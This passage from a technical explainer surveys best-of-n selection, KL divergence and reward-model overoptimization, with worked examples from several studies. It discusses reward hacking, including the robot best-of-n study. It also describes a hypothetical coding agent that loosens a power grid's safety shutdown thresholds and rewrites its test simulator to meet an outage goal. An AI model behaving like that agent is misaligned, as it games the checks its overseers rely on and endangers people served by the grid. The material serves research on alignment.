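Gui and colleagues warn that policies with the same KL divergence can behave very differently. In their experiments, response length varied widely in ways the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. Policies with the same KL divergence can also differ enormously in how often they cause rare harms.

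Suppose again that the base policy writes a certain harmful answer once in a million draws. Now consider a *spiked* policy, which returns this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base policy. It has made the harmful answer 10,000 times as likely, but its KL divergence is only

$$0.01\log 10{,}000+0.99\log 0.99\approx 0.08\ \text{nats}.$$

| Policy | KL (nats) | Highest probability ratio | Chance of the harmful answer |
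|---|---|---|---|
| Spiked policy | 0.08 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 2 | At most 2 in a million |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0.69 | 2 | At most 2 in a million |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 100 | At most 1 in 10,000 |

The spiked policy's KL divergence is less than half that of best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-n. The log of 10,000 is 9.2, but it has a weight of only 1% in the average. The drift is even easier to miss when it is measured from samples, because a test of 50 answers has a 61% chance of containing no harmful one.

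The highest ratio doesn't capture every difference either. Best-of-2 and the 0.5-quantilizer both have a highest ratio of 2, but the quantilizer's KL divergence is more than three times as large because it never returns anything from the lower half of the ranking.

The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so it can't exceed the log of the highest ratio. Both belong to a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large ratios as a parameter called the order increases. The KL divergence has order 1, and the log of the highest ratio has infinite order. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) includes a proof that the divergence never decreases as the order increases. By Mroueh's formulas, best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 at order 1, 1.66 at order 2 and 2.30 at infinite order. The spiked policy has 0.08, 4.6 and 9.2 at the same orders, so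 comparing orders 1 and 2 is enough to detect it.

A limit on KL divergence only weakly restricts how common a harmful answer can become. Some policies with the same KL divergence as best-of-100, 3.62 nats, return a one-in-a-million answer 31% of the time, compared with at most 0.01% for best-of-100 itself. Reinforcement learning usually controls drift by penalizing KL divergence, and that penalty alone doesn't cap how many times more likely an answer can become. The lack of a cap matters most when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers have enormously inflated scores, because a policy can then gain a lot of proxy reward from rare answers with very little increase in KL divergence.

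## Measured overoptimization curves

How the true reward changes as n grows depends on where a particular reward model errs, so an operator can't predict it from bounds on harm and drift. Measuring it takes quality judgements on a huge number of selected answers, and collecting them all from people would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges.

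### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues' *gold reward model* has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They created 100,000 synthetic comparisons by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they used each proxy to select answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter base policy and scored those answers with the gold model. On their scale, the base policy averages 0 and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation.

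As n grew, the average gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which they calculated from n with the standard formula. A simple curve fitted the best-of-n results:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. Each proxy has its own α and β. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the curve predicted the new results well. This makes the fit more convincing than one made only to existing data.

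The smooth curve averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

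### Where the curve peaks

The slope of the fitted curve is α − 2βd, so gold reward peaks at

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gold score peaks at a distance of α/2β, which a caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

If a proxy's peak is at $d^* = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, best-of-n reaches it at n ≈ 147 by the previous section's formula. At any distance $d$, the gain is $1-(1-d/d^*)^2$ times the peak gain.

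| n | d | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 90% |
| 147 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 81% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 66% |

With this proxy, 60,000 samples give about the same true reward as four. But the curve is flat near the top, and any n from 16 to 1,000 gets at least about 90% of the available gain. An operator who doesn't know where the peak lies can therefore stop early and still get most of the gain. Stopping at 16 instead of 147 gives up a tenth of the gain and saves almost nine-tenths of the computation. True reward also falls slowly past the peak, and the operator would need about 24 million samples per prompt to lose the whole gain.

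### Reward models, data and policies

Larger proxies reached higher gold rewards. β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the parameter count grew, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for a given proxy size.

More training comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold reward, while one pass over four times as many raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. They had guessed that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this.

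A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is surprising, since one might expect a more capable model to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. However, two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

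### Reinforcement learning on the same scale

Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to optimize the policy against the same kind of proxies. Gold reward again rose and then fell, but it followed a different curve, R = d(α − β log d), with separately fitted values of α and β. Gold reward took far more KL divergence to reach its peak, and far more to decline from it, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

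Part of the reason is that best-of-n only selects from the base policy's answers, while reinforcement learning changes the policy again at every step. Its KL divergence from the base policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence can be unrelated to reward, because training can shift the model towards phrasings that change neither reward model's score.

KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing methods, although it works well for tracking one method. Best-of-n looks far more efficient than reinforcement learning on the KL scale, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. On that plot, reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but peaked at a slightly higher gold reward than best-of-n.

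A penalty on KL divergence didn't help much either. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, so its effect was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Later work found similar humps under other training methods. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's preferences between summaries as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so we probably shouldn't read much into the choice between the two formulas. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained by reinforcement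 learning on rubric scores, which grade answers against written criteria. Its gold score on a medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the gold score had fallen, although the proxy score had climbed to 72%.

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning by counting samples. The paper used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it trained with reinforcement learning to draw what a prompt asks for. In two rounds of human judging on 398 new prompts, the base model's best-of-16 image, chosen by an off-the-shelf vision-language model, came 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points behind a single image from the trained version.

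Most of that gap came from the one-fifth of prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these, a person looking through eight images from the base model found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the other four-fifths, best-of-16 was about as good as the trained model. How many samples it takes to match training therefore depends on how often the base policy produces a good answer. With 128 tries per prompt, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not. With 1,024 tries, the base model solved half of those. Bhatnagar estimates that best-of-16 would take more compute than 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

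### How much selection the comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question of data that Gao and colleagues had left open. In their model, every possible answer has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt. A policy learns about rewards only from M comparisons and may drift at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about them. They proved that its expected gain is at most

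$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit on the gain in true reward is the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. If true reward is normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ, raising its mean by g requires a divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K), even when the policy is optimized on the true reward itself.

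The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those yields only the average reward in expectation. The best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Even with perfect knowledge of the compared answers, the gain is therefore at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

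Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons that achieves the same growth rate up to a constant factor, by comparing every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), no information remains to guide further selection. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to M under the upper bound and to √M under the construction.

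This theory predicts that expected true reward levels off with more optimization but never falls. Its proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so its scores are right on average, even for the answers it selects. Expected true reward can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some of its top answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest average gold reward and recorded the gain at that n.

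For the smallest proxy, a line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The result held up with exponential reweighting of the answers instead of best-of-n. It also held up with noise that flipped about a third of the labels, although log M then fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) over log M. The experiments show clearly that gains grow very slowly with data, and somewhat less clearly that the square root belongs in the formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

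These are best-case gains, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to choose n. An operator has no gold reward and must guess the best n. The paper plots gold reward against n for four amounts of data but gives no numbers for the n at which it peaked or how far it fell afterwards. Its measurements therefore show the height of the peak, and Gao and colleagues' measurements remain the better evidence on the decline.

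### Robot actions and a faulty simulator

A robot's success or failure is easier to measure than the quality of a text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the robot had to do tasks such as putting an apple on a plate without breaking safety rules, such as not touching a nearby hand. At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it, half for safety and half for progress. The robot carried out the top-scoring sequence, and then the process repeated.

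Khattar and colleagues added errors only to the simulator that did the scoring. One version misplaced objects at random, typically by about 10 centimetres. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The team ran 60 cases ten times each, with N up to 75. The middle row of the table pools the three kinds of error.

| Selection | Safe completion | Runs with a rule violation |
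|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty simulators, N = 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate simulator, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selecting with a faulty simulator was better on average than not selecting. It produced just over half of the improvement in safe completion that an accurate simulator gave, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations.

On some groups of tasks, results instead got worse as N increased. On the hardest human-safety tasks with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the simulator misplaced objects, completion fell from five runs in ten at N = 5 to one in ten at N = 75. In a banana task with the under-responsive arm, violations rose from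 four runs in ten at N = 5 to eight in ten at N = 50.

Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples after seeing the results. Other groups recovered at large N or improved. The fall from 82% to 70% also isn't a clear case of overoptimization, because the average predicted reward fell over the same range. Extra candidates can't lower the expected top score in any one situation, so the robot's earlier choices must have led it into different situations at N = 75, which may explain some of the loss.

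The individual decisions are better evidence that selection was finding errors. For the simulator that misplaced objects, Khattar and colleagues replayed saved sets of candidates with a stricter rule that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe and took the highest-scoring one left. This rule still picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75 candidates. More candidates gave the rule more chances to find an action that the simulator wrongly rated as safe. Softer selection reduced the damage in some conditions, as a later section describes.

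### How often true quality falls

The results from Gao and colleagues' proxies, Aouad and colleagues' comparisons and Khattar and colleagues' simulators all suggest that the scorer's accuracy is the main limit on what search can achieve. In Khattar and colleagues' study, five candidates brought safe completion to about 50% with an accurate simulator, while 75 candidates didn't reach that level with the faulty ones. The three studies agree less about the downturn. Gao and colleagues found one in the average over many prompts, while Khattar and colleagues found it only in some groups of tasks.

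In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked how common downturns are when the true reward is whether an answer is correct. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Only one of the 65 combinations, a reward model on short programming problems, showed a clear rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. On the same problems, three other reward models lowered accuracy already at N = 2, and by N = 32 they had lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent the decline.

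The rarity of downturns up to N = 32 is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results, because 32 samples amount to only 2.5 nats. A proxy that peaks at n = 147 would still be improving at n = 32. Gui, Shao and colleagues tested four reward models on maths problems with up to 256 samples, and found no statistically supported fall when the reward model saw both the question and the answer. That range is still too short to rule out the example curve, which loses less than 1% of its peak gain by n = 256. For someone who draws a few dozen samples, a scorer that is bad at the task from the start looks like a bigger danger than sampling past the peak.

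### What stands in for the true reward

Using one reward model to grade another is less reliable when both make the same errors. In the sponge riddle, the gold model scored the sentence about potholes above the right answer, "a sponge." If the proxy shares an error like this, selection can exploit it and the measured gold reward will go up. Shared errors are more likely in Gao and colleagues' setup because their proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and learned from its labels. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which should reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues note that their setup also leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

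In Bhatnagar's image experiment, the measured gap between best-of-16 and reinforcement learning depended on the judge. In the first round of human judging, best-of-16 trailed reinforcement learning by 5.5 points. The gap on the same images was almost twice as large with an automatic judge of the same kind as the reward used in the reinforcement learning. Another automatic judge, of the same kind as the best-of-16 selector, showed no gap.

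Khattar and colleagues avoided this problem by counting completed tasks and violations, but they chose simulator errors that are easy to control, namely random misplacement and a uniformly stronger or weaker arm. A learned scorer may instead make errors on particular objects or movements, and a robot that selects at every step could encounter them repeatedly. The accurate and faulty simulators also used the same scoring formula, so comparing their scores can't reveal a flaw in the formula.

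The curve has been tested against human ratings only near its start. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives the formula A√KL + B·KL for the gain in human-rated quality under a small amount of optimization. With A = α and B = −β, this is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. The derivation uses exponential reweighting of a fixed set of items and needs only mild conditions on the proxy. The formula should therefore fit well near the start for almost any proxy, and a good fit there doesn't imply a later collapse. Choi and colleagues found that it predicted human ratings better than simpler rules, but they tested it only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 is already at 0.19.

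WebGPT's human evaluation went further, to 64 samples (about 3.2 nats), and the judges still preferred the selected answers to unselected ones. Beyond that, up to the 60,000 samples used by Gao and colleagues, these studies measured text quality only with reward models, not human judges.

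## Why selecting harder can lower true quality

A reward model's score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. An answer can get the highest of n scores because V is high, because X is high, or both. Whether true reward keeps rising with n depends on whether a very high score is more likely to come from a high V or a high X.

### Errors that dilute the gain

Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. If an answer scores u points above average, its true reward is on average only a fraction σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) of u above average. The rest is error. Let $a_n$ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Best-of-n then gives these average gains:

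$$\text{proxy}=a_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2},\qquad \text{true}=a_n\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}}.$$

At n = 100, $a_n$ is 2.51. If both standard deviations are 1, the selected answer has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77, so half of the apparent gain is error. This is the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law. It makes scores misleading, but true reward keeps rising with n, to 2.29 at n = 1,000. With this form alone, the only reason to stop at a small n is to save compute.

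### Rare, severe errors

Now suppose the reward model scores 99.9% of answers exactly right, and their true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The other 0.1% get the top score but are worth −5. Best-of-n returns one of these whenever the batch contains one, so its expected true reward is

$$0.999^n a_n-5\,(1-0.999^n).$$

| n | Chance of returning a severe error | True reward, rare severe errors | True reward, normal errors |
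|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.47 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.90 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −1.97 | 2.29 |

True reward peaks near n = 50. By about n = 470, the selected answer is no better than a single unselected one. This is the *extremal* form of Goodhart's law, in which the relationship between score and quality for ordinary answers no longer holds at extreme scores. The reward model in this example would still look excellent in an ordinary test, since it misjudges only about 0.2% of random pairs.

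Errors like these can arise when a score gives some weight to an irrelevant feature. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible answers, with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the worst one 2%. The score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that the worst answer has a lot of, so the worst answer narrowly scores highest. Score and true quality still have a correlation of 0.88 under the base policy. With best-of-n, average true quality rises from 0.74 at n = 1 to 0.84 at n = 4, then falls to 0.47 at n = 100.

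A test at small n can easily miss such a flaw. Gui, Shao and colleagues proved that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of ranks can change expected true reward by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the full range of rewards. For δ = 0.001 and n = 32, that is 3% of the range. The flaw can have a large effect only when n approaches 1/δ, so a curve that is still rising at n = 32 is little evidence of what happens at n = 1,000.

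They also found a real case in which the highest-scoring answers were worse than average. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored answers to maths problems without being given the questions. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the answers overall. Accuracy under best-of-n peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at n = 256. When the model was given the questions, the top 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average. The clear decline also disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unusual input format may have caused part of the failure.

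### How fast large errors become rare

The severe errors above were added by hand. To see when ordinary random error has a similar effect, suppose half of the base policy's answers are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0). A score of 10 can come from a good answer with an error of 9 or a bad answer with an error of 10. The odds that the answer is good are therefore the probability density of an error of 9 divided by that of an error of 10.

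| Error distribution | Odds of a good answer at score 10 | At score 100 | Share of good answers as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,360 to 1 | About 10⁴³ to 1 | 100% |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential), scale 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| Power law, density proportional to 1/x⁴ | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 50% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With power-law errors, the two are almost equally common, so a very high score mostly indicates a huge error and is only weak evidence of quality. In that case, as the score increases, the share of good answers first rises above 50% and then falls back towards it.

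Gui, Shao and colleagues proved the general result for independent errors and a true reward with upper and lower limits. In their simulations with n up to 512, true reward fell for all the heaviest-tailed errors they tried, however well the score correlated with true reward. With a much thinner power-law tail, true reward was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They studied selectors that keep the top fraction α of options by measured score, which are quantilizers with q = α. When errors in the score follow a power law, their rough rule is that selecting from a smaller fraction than the top 14% can be counterproductive, even if the correlation between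 score and goal is 0.99. Selecting safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

These results assume that the size of the error doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. Without that assumption, even normal errors can cause a decline. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, best-of-n first improves accuracy and then reduces it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives the approximate n at which the best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring correct one:

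$$n^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With σ_c = 1 and a gap of 1 between the means, this is about 7 for σ_w = 1.5, about 260 for σ_w = 1.3 and about 270,000 for σ_w = 1.2. An operator would have to know the two spreads very precisely to predict the turning point.

### KL divergence with light and heavy tails

The usual defence against overoptimization is to stay close to the base policy in KL divergence, but how much this helps also depends on the tails. The previous section gave a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the gain in a normally distributed reward. Mroueh showed that the same limit holds for any reward that is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ under the base policy, meaning its tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

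For best-of-100 the limit is 2.69σ, and selecting on a normally distributed reward itself raises that reward by 2.51σ. If the tails are fatter, closer to exponential, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. Applying the inequality to the true reward also shows that true reward can't fall by more than this limit, however bad the proxy is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers still fatter tails. It calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with t > 0. It proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily small.

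The proof constructs the policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t, leaving the relative frequencies on either side unchanged. The average score rises by about c or more, because scores above t now occur with probability c/t. If $\bar F(t)$ is the original chance of exceeding t, the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

Suppose $\bar F(t)=1/t^3$ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy scores above t 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, the divergence falls to 0.002 nats, and the gain is similar or larger. If $\bar F(t)$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats for both policies.

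If the true reward is sub-Gaussian, Mroueh's inequality limits its gain to about 0.07σ at a KL divergence of 0.002 nats. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely increases, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem also applies to language models, because a model can in principle be trained to produce any distribution over texts. But it shows only that such policies exist. Training with a KL penalty may produce a different policy, and Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow.

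Best-of-n cannot produce the policy in this construction at any ordinary n, because the policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%, making it 10 million times as likely. The proxy reward from best-of-n also grows slowly under many heavy-tailed distributions. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers tails that shrink like $\exp(-x^\theta)$, which are heavy when θ is below 1. The highest of n scores grows like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, so going from n = 100 to n = 10,000 multiplies it by about 1.4 for θ = 2 and about 4 for θ = 1/2.

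Slow growth in the proxy doesn't guarantee that true reward improves, however. Kwa and colleagues also studied a quantilizer that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true reward returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit. Both results also apply to best-of-n, because the winner is a random draw from the answers that would beat the runner-up. The runner-up's score is therefore the threshold, and it rises with n.

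### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. The shape of the distribution was ambiguous for the larger model's scores on random tokens.

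Random sampling is unlikely to turn up very rare texts, so they also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was extremely improbable under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. This is evidence against heavy tails in these models, though a stronger search might find worse sequences, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

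The result seems to conflict with the falling gold rewards that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, because independent, light-tailed errors shouldn't produce a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true reward, so that text that exploits the reward model also tends to be worse. They say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails. If dependence is the cause, checking that scores look normally distributed can't rule out overoptimization.

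### Very capable optimizers

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. In one example, a coding agent maintains a power grid's software. Its goal is to reduce outages and pass simulation tests, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then rewrites the simulator.

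In their model, the agent knows how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare two baselines: a robot with random control software, which falls over and does little harm, and a superintelligent robot with a random goal, which might rearrange the world to achieve it. They define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold v between these baselines.

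Their main theorem says how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid this:

$$\text{bits needed}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(v\,\|\,b).$$

Here b is the expected true reward from pursuing the best random goal, plus half its standard deviation, and D is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. The quantity p is the highest average chance that a capable agent can bring about any one specific outcome. If p is small, most safe outcomes on a list will be unreachable, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p of them. With v = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p equal to one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A human comparison provides at most one bit, and OpenAI's summarization dataset had about 65,000 comparisons.

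Aouad and colleagues describe the result as catastrophe "with high probability", but the theorem concerns an average over possible rewards and environments. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether another is, whereas real reward models generalize between similar cases.

Marklund and colleagues give a second theorem in which outcomes within a group share the same reward, and argue that the required information stays as large. Their argument relies on all outcomes in a group being reachable or unreachable together. If a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running", p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about 4 bits.

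Best-of-100 also differs greatly from the agent in the model, since it chooses among 100 answers from a policy that has already learned a lot about what people want. A third theorem, which fits best-of-100 better, shows that under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward allows some proxy, optimized gently enough, to beat the best uninformed policy. This supports limited selection in principle, but it doesn't determine how much selection is safe with a particular reward model.

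### What the factor of n still guarantees

The n-fold harm bound holds in all these cases because it doesn't depend on the reward model. In the example with severe errors, the bound caps the rate of bad answers at 1% for n = 10 and 10% for n = 100. The actual rates are 1.0% and 9.5%, so the bound is nearly exact. At n = 1,000 the cap reaches 100% and no longer restricts anything.

The bound on harm grows much faster than the benefit of selection. Even with a perfect scorer and normally distributed quality, going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 raises the selected answer's expected quality only from 2.51 to 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the harm the bound allows grows tenfold. The bound also doesn't guarantee any benefit. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, the answer selected from 1,000 samples might be barely better than a single draw.

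The bound also helps little when most of the base policy's average harm comes from rare, enormous harms, because testing would probably miss them.

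## Soft and randomized selection

An operator who worries about errors at the top of the ranking can draw fewer samples, or draw many but not always return the highest-scoring one. Picking at random from the top k of N candidates, as described earlier, is one way to do the latter, but it ignores the differences between their scores, which soft best-of-n takes into account.

### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduced the method. It draws n answers from the base policy and scores them, as best-of-n does. It then returns answer i with probability

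$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{r_j/\lambda}},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score and λ is the *temperature* of the choice, a separate setting from the temperature at which the model writes. As λ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary, or hard, best-of-n. As λ grows, all n candidates become equally likely, which is the same as sampling from the base policy. Here is one batch of five candidates at two temperatures:

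| Candidate | Score | Chance at λ = 1 | Chance at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 40.5% | 72.7% |
| B | 1.8 | 33.1% | 26.8% |
| C | 1.0 | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| D | 0.4 | 8.2% | 0.02% |
| E | −0.5 | 3.3% | 0.0003% |

Even at the lower temperature, B is selected more than a quarter of the time, because its score is only 0.2 below A's. At a given temperature, the odds between two candidates depend only on the gap between their scores. Since a reward model's score gaps are log odds of a labeler's preference, soft best-of-n at λ = 1 and n = 2 returns each answer as often as the reward model predicts a labeler would choose it.

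If λ stays fixed while n grows, soft best-of-n approaches a policy that multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. No other policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy has a higher average score. The paper proves that the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and this target shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible in general. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most

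$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big).$$

At λ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is 0.014 nats. At λ = 0.1, it takes about 55,000 samples to lower the bound to 0.1 nats. A low-temperature target puts most of its probability on rare, high-scoring answers, and a small batch may not contain any.

### The size of a score

A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, while soft selection also uses their size. In the previous section's example of severe errors, 0.1% of answers are worth −5 but get an inflated score, and the reward model scores the rest correctly. The table shows how often each rule returns one of these flawed answers with unlimited samples.

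| Inflated score | Soft selection, λ = 1 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2% | 1% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 1% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 1% |

Among ordinary answers, soft selection at λ = 1 favors quality less strongly than the quantilizer does, raising the average by 1 standard deviation rather than about 1.75. But one answer in 1,000 can make up most of soft selection's output if its score is inflated enough.

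A finite batch limits the damage, because soft best-of-n can only return an answer from the batch. Like hard best-of-n, it makes any answer at most n times as likely as a single draw would. At n = 100, a batch contains a flawed answer 9.5% of the time, and if flawed answers have an inflated score of 10, soft selection returns one almost as often. A random pick from the top 10 of 100 still returns a flawed answer only 1% of the time.

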